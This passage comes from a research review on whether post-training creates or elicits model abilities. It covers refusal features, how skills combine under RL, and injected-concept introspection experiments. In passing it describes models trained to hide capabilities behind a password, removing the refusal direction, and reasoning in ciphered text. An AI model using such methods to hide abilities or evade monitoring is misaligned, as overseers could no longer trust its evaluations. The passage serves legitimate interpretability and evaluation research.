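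Some of these differences are less certain than others. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their prompts, the ranking of components in Gemma was unstable after SFT and ORPO. They also used the same random seed for every run, so they can't say how much two runs of the same method would differ. In a model trained to reason first, whether it will refuse may not be settled by the end of the prompt, so a weaker refusal signal there wouldn't be surprising.

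The base models could already distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones, and they sometimes refused. Post-training reliably connected that distinction to refusal, and different methods seem to have made the connection in different ways. These results suggest that refusal was not a single mechanism already latent in the base model.

### What a shared or new feature can establish

A shared feature shows that the base model represented something similar on the tested text. Without evidence that the feature also affects what the base model writes, researchers can conclude at most that the behavior was latent as an unused representation. Even when the two models share all of a behavior's features, the behavior can still be new, because fine-tuning may have connected those features for the first time.

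A new feature shows that the base model's activations contained little of that direction at one layer and on the tested text. How little depends on the threshold for calling a feature new. In Minder and colleagues' analysis, a feature could count as chat-specific even if its multiplier for reconstructing the base model's activations was almost half its multiplier for the chat model's. The base model may also represent the same thing at another layer, in other contexts, or as a combination of features that the fine-tuned model has merged into one. Merging them might save the model a step without giving it any new ability.

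Finding that a feature is new or shared does not show how often the base model would produce the behavior, because a shared feature might remain unused through thousands of samples. It also does not show how much training would make the behavior reliable, because a new feature might be easy to learn from a few examples.

Model diffing is most useful when researchers can check it against a change whose origin they know. The false-fact models allow this check because their training documents contained claims that the starting models rejected. If a diffing method shows only reused features in these models, it is either missing the new content or describing it too broadly, as "baking" rather than as a particular false belief about oven temperature. A similar result from that method for refusal or reasoning would then be weak evidence that fine-tuning had added nothing specific.

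## Training experiments in which the answer is known

When a test suggests that a base model already had some behavior, researchers usually can't check the result, because they don't know all that the model learned from trillions of tokens. To find out when a test is misleading, they need models whose training they control. They can teach a model some skills, withhold others, fine-tune it, and see whether the test gives the right answer. Most of these experiments study composition, in which a model has to combine skills it learned separately.

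### Combining known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions with meaningless names such as func_16. Each function changes a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels or sorting its characters. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definitions and had it solve problems that each used one function. They then fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, a method called rejection fine-tuning, with the definitions removed from the prompts so that it had to memorize what each function did.

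The model could now compute f(x) and g(x), but its training so far had never included f(g(x)). Yuan and colleagues then trained copies of it with RL, rewarding only correct final answers. A copy trained on single functions reached about 90 percent accuracy on single functions, but stayed below 25 percent on two nested functions and near zero on three. A model that applied each function in turn with 90 percent accuracy would solve about 81 percent of pairs and 73 percent of triples, so most of the difficulty was in combining the functions.

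RL on pairs worked much better. On functions that never appeared in the RL problems, the trained model solved 64 percent of pairs and 27 percent of triples, while rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs reached 15 percent and at most 2.6 percent. Before RL on pairs, the model's errors usually came from ignoring all but one function or misreading the nesting. Afterward, most of its errors on triples were mistakes in applying a single function.

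Yuan and colleagues also compared pass@k before and after RL on a mix of single functions and pairs. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up with the RL model as k grew, as base models did in Yue and colleagues' experiments. With five functions, the RL model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the curves converged in earlier studies partly because the base models could already solve most of the problems.

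The experiment controls what the model knew about the functions, but not what it knew about combining functions. Llama's pretraining data almost certainly included nested function calls in code. The starting model could also solve some pairs, which gave RL successes to reinforce. Training on 116,000 single-function solutions may even have taught the model to stop after one function. If so, RL on pairs partly restored an earlier ability. Testing the original Llama model on nested functions with their definitions in the prompt would help settle this.

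The need to train on pairs may explain a negative result in *OMEGA* (2025). RL on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each skill above 69 percent, but the models mostly failed on problems that needed two skills together. Yuan and colleagues point out that this training did not reward combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on combined tasks improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

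### Combining memory with the prompt

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied questions that require a model to combine facts it remembers with facts in the prompt. They generated biographies of fictional people, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on some of the facts, and supplied others only in the prompt. For example, to name the occupation of a chief editor's business partner, the model might have to read the editor's name in the prompt and remember the rest.

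One copy of the model had SFT on questions that needed only memory and questions that needed only the prompt. Another had SFT on combined questions, which needed both. Both copies then went through RL on the same combined questions. For the first copy, pass@k after RL stayed clearly above its level before RL up to k = 512, the largest value tested. For the second, the gap closed by k = 32. Cheng and colleagues conclude that RL built a new skill in the first copy and only amplified an existing one in the second.

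Pass@k distinguished two training histories that the researchers knew to be different. But before RL, the first copy already answered 24 to 35 percent of the combined questions correctly on a single attempt, depending on how unfamiliar the questions were, so the persistent gap doesn't show that it was unable to combine the skills. The gap at 512 attempts must come from other questions, on which the first copy's success rate was very low.

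Another of their results looks more like elicitation. With either SFT or RL, as few as 50 combined examples noticeably improved the copy that had learned the skills separately. If a behavior counts as latent when a little training brings it out, much of this one was latent. Pass@k and the amount of training needed therefore give conflicting evidence about whether the behavior was latent, even though the model's relevant training is known.

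Accuracy before RL poorly predicted accuracy after it. Copies that had SFT on a small share of the combined questions started at about the same accuracy as the copy that had learned the two skills separately, but RL hardly improved them, while it nearly doubled the accuracy of the separate-skills copy. Copies that had learned only one of the two skills didn't generalize well after RL either.

### A pattern held out of Countdown

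In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, sorted solutions by their pattern. For example, 9/3 + 1 has the pattern A/B + C. They removed A/B + C from the RL training data, along with 14 four-number patterns that contain it or reduce to it after one step, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the rest.

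They then sampled 1,024 responses to every test puzzle from both the base model and the RL model. Ten test puzzles called for each pattern, so each model had 10,240 chances to use each pattern correctly. The table gives the number of correct uses on those puzzles, followed by the number of all uses across the test.

| Held-out pattern | Base model (correct / all uses) | After RL (correct / all uses) |
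|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 127 / 1,335 | 5,631 / 5,705 |
| A × B + C/D | 32 / 919 | 6,570 / 9,728 |
| (A − B)/C + D | 107 / 11,018 | 269 / 6,358 |
| A/(B + C) + D | 0 / 18 | 619 / 2,445 |

The base model could write all of these patterns, but it rarely used them on the right puzzles. RL taught it when to use some of them, although no training puzzle had required them. RL had much less effect on its use of the pattern (A − B)/C + D.

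Even with these counts, it is hard to say whether A/B + C was latent. The base model used it correctly in 1.2 percent of its responses to the puzzles that called for it. At that rate, 128 attempts at a typical puzzle would include a success about 80 percent of the time. But there are only about 108 distinct expressions for three numbers, so a blind guess would be right almost as often as one of the model's responses. Still, nearly a tenth of the base model's uses of the pattern were correct, although only 10 of the 180 three-number puzzles called for it. The model may therefore have had a weak ability to recognize when the pattern fits.

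The evidence that RL added something is stronger for A/(B + C) + D. The base model had no successes in 10,240 responses, so its average success rate was probably below one in 3,400. The RL model's rate was about 6 percent, at least 200 times higher. Park and colleagues don't classify their results as either discovery or sharpening, because the way the skills developed during training fits both.

### Measuring the base model before RL

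Training on combined problems doesn't always help. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on problems with three to five parts improved a model whose SFT data had included two-part problems, but not a model that had learned only the separate skills. The paper describes the second result as being in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

Qu argues that such studies disagree because their models start in different states, and proposes taking two measurements before RL. Full-solution support is the chance that the model produces at least one complete solution within the largest number of attempts the researcher can afford. Coverage measures the component skills. For each step j of a known solution, the researcher supplies the correct intermediate result, specifies the operation, and estimates the probability qⱼ that the model carries it out. The coverage of problem x is

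c(x) = minⱼ qⱼ(x)

If a model performs three steps with probabilities 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40, coverage is 0.40, because the weakest step limits the whole solution.

When support and coverage are both high, Qu expects RL to amplify solutions the model already produces. Qu calls a task composition-limited when coverage is high but support is low, meaning the model has the components but can't reliably combine them. A task is acquisition-limited when both are low, and the model probably needs to learn the missing skills before RL can help. High support with low coverage suggests a faulty measurement or a model that solves the problem in an unexpected way.

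Researchers should choose their thresholds and classify each task before they see the RL results. Otherwise they could explain any result by deciding afterward whether the components were present. Qu also suggests supplying the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often the model finishes it. A model that fails alone but usually finishes when given the first two steps can perform the later steps but has trouble reaching them.

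Qu tested these ideas with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 41872 gives 18724 and then 48724. The problems required two to four operations, including at least one of each. Qu gave three small models different SFT and then the same RL procedure. The table shows their single-attempt success rates before and after RL.

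| SFT before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17% | 0.1 → 23% | 0.5 → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 48% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6 → 45% | 55 → 98% | 5 → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75 → 99% | 96 → 99% | 19 → 87% |

After learning F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any held-out problem in 64 attempts. RL then failed completely on both Qwen models because they had no successful responses to learn from. After training on 100 examples that combined F and G, they occasionally succeeded, and RL made those successes much more common.

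The apparent exception is Gemma, which improved even though it had solved none of the 150 held-out problems before RL. Qu later found that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these rare successes were enough for RL to start working. If the held-out problems were equally hard, a sample of 150 would contain no solved problem about 64 percent of the time, so Gemma's failure on them was unsurprising.

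The experiment gives more reason to use full-solution support than to use coverage. Models that had learned F and then seen 300 combined examples almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, yet they sometimes used G correctly within a longer solution. A test of isolated skills would have wrongly suggested that they didn't have G. Qu acknowledges that the results don't yet show that coverage predicts anything that full-solution support doesn't.

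These results also suggest why RL worked for Yuan and colleagues, whose starting model could already solve some of the pairs. In *Select and Improve*, the two-part examples may have provided the occasional successes that RL needed.

### Changing what pretraining provides

Both Llama and Qu's models had gone through ordinary pretraining, where they could have learned about combining steps in general. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small transformer from scratch. Their data consisted of words made from 20 symbols and rules for rewriting them. A rule might expand b into dff or contract dff back into b. The pretraining examples were long random sequences in which each step applied one rule.

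RL then trained the model to contract a word to a single target symbol within 256 tokens. The hardest problems needed too many steps to fit within the limit, so the model had to find shortcuts. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model can save a step by contracting bae directly to a. The pretraining data contained none of these combined steps.

Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts at each problem. Afterward, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. Because Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, they could check every step. In its early successes, the model mostly applied one rule at a time. After about 12,500 training iterations, valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a", became more common than single-rule steps.

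Rejection fine-tuning also produced shortcuts, but many of them broke the rules. It trains the model to copy everything in a successful response, including invalid steps that happened not to prevent a correct final answer. RL also learns from failures, so it gives no net reinforcement to an invalid step that is equally common in successful and failed responses.

With a higher token limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of the hardest problems by applying one rule at a time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that RL created the shortcuts than that it created the ability to reach the answer.

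Abdulsalam and colleagues then changed the pretraining data to see what the shortcuts depended on. When the data only weakly favored contractions, the same RL procedure never reliably produced shortcuts. When the data favored them more strongly, shortcuts appeared earlier and more often. To check whether this was because the model had more practice with contractions, they made another dataset with about as many contractions as the strongly weighted one, but fewer in a row. RL then worked about as poorly as it did with the weaker preference. The model evidently needed to have seen several contractions in a row, which testing each rule by itself would not have revealed.

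Qu describes related work on ordinary reasoning. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues varied the mixture of pretraining data and found that RL concentrated a model's outputs on patterns it had learned from that mixture. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues found that further pretraining on text rich in habits such as checking and backtracking made later RL more effective. These experiments show that pretraining data can determine which behaviors post-training brings out. By themselves, they don't show whether the data led the model to produce a behavior occasionally before post-training or only made the behavior easier to learn.

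### Known cases outside composition

Researchers can also hide a capability that a model is known to have. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring them out without it. Fine-tuning worked best. Few-shot prompts and supplying the start of the response worked reasonably well, but steering was ineffective. The steering result is another reason not to conclude much from the failed attempt to steer the base Llama model into backtracking. But a capability that training has hidden may behave differently from one that pretraining left unused, so success rates on these models may not carry over to base models.

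*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits how much fine-tuning can teach by training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters. This recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, which seems far too little to teach a broad skill from nothing but would be enough to store a simple arbitrary rule. For example, a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another takes only about 88 bits to specify. The number of parameters is therefore most informative when researchers also know how much information the task requires.

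*All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2026) reports that models that reason well in ordinary language struggle to reason in ciphered text. A model's existing reasoning skill therefore doesn't automatically carry over to a new way of writing.

### Whether combining known skills counts as creation

Yuan and colleagues say that learning to combine known functions counts as a new skill, which they define as a strategy that lets a model solve previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining what it can already do. What their model learned was also quite general. The 25 functions can form 625 ordered pairs, and the model succeeded on pairs that its RL problems had never included, so it hadn't simply memorized combinations.

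Some of the ability carried over to another task. Yuan and colleagues taught a model basic Countdown skills and then gave it RL only on string functions. When the RL included pairs of functions, accuracy on three-number Countdown puzzles rose from about 17 to 35 percent. RL on single functions raised it to only about 20 percent, and a model without the basic Countdown skills failed completely. The model seems to have learned something about combining steps that it could use on another task if it already knew that task's basic steps.

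Qu's Qwen models are another reason to treat combining operations as a separate ability. They could perform both operations almost perfectly, but they couldn't solve the combined problems or learn to from RL alone. Someone who called the combined behavior latent because its components were present would have wrongly expected RL to bring it out.

Many of these results can also reasonably be called elicitation. RL generally needed the model to succeed occasionally at the start, and it made those successes more common. Qu's models improved after a few hundred combined examples, and 50 were enough to help in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. Applying one function and then another is common in computer code, so RL may have taught Llama only to do this with some new names.

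Neither "never" nor "always" works as a general rule for whether combining known parts creates a new capability. If it never does, a model can't gain any new writing ability, because it already has every token it needs. If it always does, an ordinary sentence that nobody has written before is a new capability.

The definition based on accessible support gives more useful answers because it classifies a behavior by whether the base model could produce it within a stated budget. By this definition, with a budget of 1,024 attempts, training created the solutions to Abdulsalam and colleagues' hardest problems. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, training elicited answers to the combined questions that the starting model already answered on a quarter or a third of its attempts, although this may not be true of some harder questions.

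Even when training creates a behavior, its parts may have been latent in the base model as rare outputs. Suppose a solution needs three shortcuts, and the base model finds each one once in 1,000 attempts. The complete solution is too rare to sample. But if easier problems require only one shortcut each, the model can learn the shortcuts separately through RL, after a few thousand attempts, and then use them together. It is reasonable to say that training elicited the shortcuts and created the complete solution. Calling the whole behavior "latent" would hide how much the order of the training problems contributed.

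### From small tasks to large models

The benefit of practice at combining problems is the easiest finding to reproduce in larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second needed the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. Compared with RL on separate problems, RL on pairs raised accuracy from 40 to 69 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58 to 78 percent for one with 30 billion. These models could already solve many of the chains without practicing on pairs, so the results show an improvement in reliability rather than a new ability.

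Abdulsalam and colleagues found stronger evidence that training had created a new ability when they repeated their experiment with Qwen3-4B. They gave logical operations meaningless names, taught the model to simplify circuits one operation at a time, and then used RL to train it on circuits too long to simplify that way within the token limit. At four increasing levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any of them within 1,024 attempts. The trained model also learned to replace "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, although its training had never required this shortcut.

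Using a larger model made the result more realistic but meant giving up control over pretraining. Qwen's pretraining data probably included much Boolean algebra, so the model may have recognized a familiar simplification once it had learned what the new names meant. To rule this out, a researcher would have to search the pretraining data or train a comparable model without Boolean algebra in its data.

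Other experiments with larger models are less favorable to RL. Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, taught models with up to 32 billion parameters to write programs from 119 basic operations on grids. They found that SFT determined how many operations the models could combine, and that RL maintained this ability without extending it to deeper combinations. A few SFT examples that couldn't be solved by a shortcut helped more than did ten times as many examples that could. But Yuan and colleagues found that RL on pairs enabled models to solve deeper combinations. The two studies' tasks and SFT data differ too much to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

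Real tasks are also harder to divide into components. A string problem has one correct sequence of functions, but a mathematical theorem can often be proved in several ways, each requiring different skills. A researcher who tests the skills for one proof may conclude that the model can't prove the theorem when it could do so another way. Pretraining also exposes large models to so many combinations of ordinary skills that RL on everyday tasks may amplify existing behaviors more often than these experiments suggest. The experiments show that RL can create a behavior from known components, but not how often it does so in a model trained on most of the web.

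## Detecting injected concepts: several tests applied to one behavior

Some post-trained models can detect when researchers have altered their activations. Developers don't deliberately train models to do this, and base models seem unable to do it, so it is unclear where the ability comes from. Several groups have tested the ability with different methods, sometimes on the same released checkpoints.

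*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced the task. To make a vector for a concept such as bread, researchers record a model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average activations for other words. They tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials. On those trials they add the vector to the model's activations, and on every trial they ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of injected trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

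The model's yes-or-no answer about whether a concept was injected is harder to explain than its ability to name the concept. Adding a bread vector makes a model more likely to say "bread" whatever the question is, but the vector contains nothing about having been injected.

### Why false alarms matter

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the task to Gemma3-27B before and after post-training. The base model answered yes in 39.5 to 41.7 percent of injected trials, except at the strongest setting, and in 42.3 percent of control trials, which had no injection. The released assistant answered yes in about 38 percent of injected trials and in none of the controls. The base model looks slightly better on the injected trials alone, so the improvement from post-training was in the answers on control trials.

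Psychologists separate a person's ability to detect a signal from their willingness to say yes. They measure the first, called sensitivity, as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For the base model, d′ is between about −0.07 and −0.02, or practically zero. Making such a model more reluctant to say yes would lower both rates together, so reluctance alone could never produce 38 percent on one kind of trial and zero on the other.

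False alarms also rule out two of the earlier tests. If a base model answers yes 42 percent of the time, with or without an injection, then eight samples have a 99 percent chance of including at least one yes, so pass@k is useless here. Scoring the sentence "Yes, I detect an injected thought" would be no better, because the base model assigns it a fairly high probability. The behavior is a relationship between the model's answers and its activations, so only a comparison across many trials can reveal it.

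A difference between the two kinds of trial could still be an artifact if injections push a model toward "yes" on any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, and it didn't say yes more often. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found the opposite in small open models. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, an injection raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by nearly the same amount for the detection question as for a factual question whose answer is no. A general push toward "yes" can't fully explain detection in Gemma3-27B. Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors, once in each direction. Both directions triggered detection for 23 percent of the pairs. If detection depended on a single "say yes" direction,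 at most one would have worked.

Lindsey also tested several base models and found fairly high false-alarm rates and no net success. This agrees with the Gemma result, but Lindsey's score is strict because it subtracts the false-alarm rate from the percentage of injected trials in which the model both detected and correctly named the concept. A model that answered yes in 60 percent of injected trials and 40 percent of controls, and named the concept in half of its hits, would score −10 points despite being able to detect injections.

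### From checkpoint to checkpoint

To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested Olmo-3.1-32B checkpoints from pretraining, SFT, DPO and RL. The base and SFT models had many false alarms and did not distinguish injected trials from controls. After DPO, false alarms fell to about zero while the model still reported some injections. The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate rose from −11.5 points after SFT to +9.8 after DPO.

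The released checkpoints differ in both data and training method. To separate the two, Macar and colleagues did their own short training runs, each training an adapter for one pass through the same 5,000 preference pairs from Olmo's DPO data.

| Training | Starting checkpoint | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | SFT | +14.4 points |
| Another loss that contrasts the two responses | SFT | +14.3 |
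| Standard DPO | Base | +8.4 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected randomly swapped | SFT | +0.6 |
| SFT on the preferred responses | SFT | −13.5 |
| SFT on the rejected responses | SFT | −16.2 |
| DPO with every pair reversed | SFT | −21.8 |

The model had to learn which response was better. SFT on the preferred responses didn't help, and randomly swapping the preferred and rejected responses in DPO removed nearly all of the discrimination, so the form of the DPO loss wasn't enough by itself. Training on pairs from a single subject still produced gains of 7.8 points for mathematics, 8.3 for code, 14.9 for multilingual text and 3.8 for safety. Because safety data gave the smallest gain, the model probably didn't acquire the ability from lessons about how an AI should describe itself.

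The negative scores may come from garbled responses rather than from models believing that nothing had happened. Strong injections can garble a model's text, and the model that judged the responses counted incoherent ones as "no". If a model says yes half the time regardless, and an injection garbles a fifth of its responses, its score will be −10 points even though the injection didn't change how it treats the question. The same effect could hide a weak ability in the base and SFT models.

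DPO also had a much weaker effect in Gemma. The best short DPO run on the base version of Gemma3-27B scored +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for the released assistant, and a run with a different setting scored −4.9. Most of Gemma's ability must come from parts of its post-training that Macar and colleagues couldn't reproduce.

### A base model can say where, but not whether

The base model looks far more capable when asked a different question. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations for one sentence by adding random noise or setting random entries to zero. At suitable strengths, the base version of Olmo-3.1-32B could tell almost perfectly which of two sentences had altered activations, but it answered at chance when shown one sentence and asked whether its activations had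 been altered.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could identify which of nine sentences they had altered by injecting a vector. They used vectors for concepts and for random directions. With an injection at the first layer, the base version of Olmo 3 32B chose correctly 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. With an injection six layers later, accuracy was 37.7 percent, so testing only at that layer would have made the same model look much worse.

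The base model therefore has information about the disturbance and can use it in an answer. Identifying where the disturbance occurred may be easier because the model can compare the sentences with one another. To report whether it occurred at all, the model needs a standard for normal processing and must connect a departure from it with the word "yes".

A probe's success would have been poor evidence that the model had this ability. Rubin and colleagues trained a probe to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations. After only 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe was right 98.3 percent of the time, while the model itself still performed at chance. The probe reached 37.2 percent on the network's initial random weights, just as probes partly worked on the untrained image model.

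Fornasiere and colleagues also asked Olmo-3.1-32B the yes-or-no question at each stage of training, and their results for SFT disagree with those of Macar and colleagues. After SFT, the model said yes more often as the noise got stronger. DPO then made it more likely to say no, both to this question and to questions without a clear answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads. The model's sensitivity didn't fall. By their account, DPO mainly changed how readily the model said yes.

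The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their disagreement. Macar and colleagues injected a concept at one layer and judged free responses, while Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer and looked only at the model's choice between two options. It is therefore safer to conclude that Olmo first reported injected concepts reliably after DPO than that its sensitivity to disturbances began at that stage.

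### The circuit

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the released Gemma3-27B using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but break down what an MLP block computes. They found two groups of features that work in sequence.

The first group, called evidence carriers, sits mostly in the layers just after the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and they become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to particular concepts, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to many. The second group, the gates, sits in later layers and pushes the model toward answering "no". Gates are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates the evidence carriers, which suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "yes".

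To test the gates, the researchers reset up to 200 of them in injected trials to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they instead copied the gates' values from injected trials into trials without an injection, the model reported an injected thought up to 25 percent of the time. Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, as expected if the carriers normally suppress it.

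Macar and colleagues describe this circuit as absent in base models, which is the best argument that post-training created the ability. But part of their evidence adds little to the behavioral result. They replaced the output of one component at a time in base Gemma, and no replacement had much effect on detection. That is expected, because the base model's answers don't depend on whether a concept was injected, so there was no detection to disrupt.

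The gates' activity is more informative because researchers can measure it whatever the model answers. In the released model, the main gate's activity drops sharply as the injection gets stronger, whether they add or subtract the vector. In the base model, this pattern is much weaker for two of the three gates they examined and absent for the third. A weak pattern suggests that post-training strengthened something already there. But the researchers read the base model with transcoders trained on the released assistant, and these may describe the base model's features badly. Transcoders trained on the base model could show whether it has a version of the circuit in different features.

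The gates' usual role suggests that their components predate post-training. They activate most on ordinary web text in which someone is about to say no, such as "I can never say no to him", and a base model needs to predict such text too. Post-training seems to have added a connection between these features and signs of a disturbance.

### Hidden ability in models that have already been post-trained

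In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tried to bring out the ability with prompts. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the injection and asked the model about it. With a plain description of the experiment, the probability of "yes" was 0.3 percent with an injection and 0.2 percent without one. When they added a document that explained how a transformer can access its earlier states and summarized Lindsey's findings, the probability rose to 39.9 percent with an injection and 0.8 percent without one.

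The document contained no examples of injections for the model to learn from, so this is a strong case of a behavior that needed only a suitable prompt. But the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, had already been post-trained. The result shows that the post-trained model could detect injected concepts better than its usual answers suggested, but not whether its base model could detect them at all.

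The effect of the prompt was also hard to predict. Asking whether a concept seemed "particularly salient" gave 68 percent accuracy with no document and 84 percent after meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 percent.

Even with the plain description, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a strong "yes" when they converted the activations of Qwen's later layers directly into word predictions, but it mostly disappeared in the last few layers. One possible cause is that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues found some support for this in Gemma. When they removed the direction that controls refusal, detection at a moderate injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent.

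This gain may reflect only a greater tendency to answer yes. If the usual bell-curve assumptions hold, the new rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. A model with that sensitivity and a detection rate of 10.8 percent would have a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent, which most experiments could not distinguish from zero. The model may therefore have already had this sensitivity before refusal was removed.

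Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector to add to the released model's activations at layer 29. They trained it on 8,000 trials covering 400 concepts, with the right answers as targets. On 100 other concepts, the vector raised detection by 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. Because the vector is the same on every trial, it can't contain information about whether there was an injection, so the rest of the network has to supply that information.

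This doesn't prove that the network already had an unused introspection mechanism. A constant vector can push units into a range where they respond to disturbances that previously had no effect on them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, warn that fine-tuning may solve this task by installing a mechanism specific to it. They cite a Qwen model that reached 95.5 percent detection with no false alarms after being trained specifically on this task. The vector's other effects also suggest that it taught a narrow way of responding. With the vector, Gemma recognized text that someone else had written into its side of the conversation only 16 percent of the time, down from 36 percent.

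### Does learning from little data indicate elicitation?

A short training run on unrelated preferences was enough to make Olmo discriminate, which seems to suggest that the ability was nearly there already. *Bits That Count* supports this kind of inference in general. In its experiments on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, bringing out an existing capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes took only a single example.

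However, the amount of data can be interpreted only relative to how much the task requires. Donoway and colleagues show with simple models that one example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule. If a learner is choosing among 1,000 equally plausible rules, an example that rules out all but one supplies about 10 bits. "Say yes when something is unusual" may be a simple rule to learn for a network that already carries traces of every disturbance. Donoway and colleagues also warn that some early improvement comes from learning the answer format, which is easy to mistake for elicitation.

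Their measure, excess description length, can't settle the Olmo case directly. It compares training examples with new examples of the same kind, and a preference between two answers about code is not an example of injection detection. The measure would suit the trained vector experiment better, because the training examples there came from the task itself.

The content of the preference data is better evidence than its quantity. Pairs about mathematics or code can't have taught the model what an injected concept looks like, so its sensitivity to injections must come mostly from elsewhere. But preference training could have built something new, such as a general habit of answering "yes" only when something in the activations supports it, and that habit would extend to a question that was never in the data.

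### Creation or elicitation?

The argument that post-training created the behavior rests on the base models' failure to show it. Neither Gemma nor Olmo distinguished injected trials from controls before post-training, and Lindsey's base models had no net success. The gates responded weakly or not at all in base Gemma. With the prompts and injection settings that these researchers tried, the behavior could be elicited only after post-training.

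The case for elicitation is that the components of the ability seem to have existed already. Base Olmo could report where a disturbance was, the gate features appear to have an ordinary use, and training on a few thousand unrelated preferences was enough to produce some detection. The trained vector, the removal of refusal and the document about introspection are weaker evidence than their large effects suggest, because all three were used on models that could already have acquired the ability in post-training.

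Of the four senses of "latent", the one that best fits the base models is "separate components never combined". The localization results show that base Olmo had a usable representation of a disturbance, so the evidence for that component goes beyond an "unused representation". "Rare output" does not fit because "yes" answers were common but unrelated to the injections. It is still unknown whether a suitable prompt could elicit the complete behavior from the base models.

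Macar and colleagues tested base Gemma with the conversation written out as a plain transcript. A base model may continue such a transcript as science fiction, in which the AI naturally reports an injection. When the prompt asked for a scene about an AI describing its internal state, even the released Gemma began to report injections that hadn't happened. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say that comparing base and instruction-tuned models under their own protocol would be the most direct test of what post-training does, but they didn't run it.

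For that test to decide the question, researchers would need to search for prompts as widely on the base model as on the assistant, using some concepts to choose a prompt and others to test it. On each trial they would record the probability of "yes" relative to "no", then calculate how often an injected trial scores higher than a control, a measure that doesn't depend on how willing the model is to say yes. They would run the same search on a copy of the base model after a short round of DPO, like the one that reached +8.4 points in Olmo. If a prompt without examples lets the untouched base model tell injected trials from controls, the ability was latent and DPO only made it easier to see. If the search finds such a prompt only for the copy, the preference training created the ability, at least as far as a search of that size can show.

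## What the tests show about the assistant character

Most post-trained models answer as the same kind of character, a helpful and knowledgeable AI with a product name such as Claude. Researchers disagree about whether post-training selects this character from the many a base model can already imitate or builds a new agent with its own goals. This question is harder to test than whether a model can solve a problem, because a character is a pattern of many traits across many situations.

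### The persona selection model

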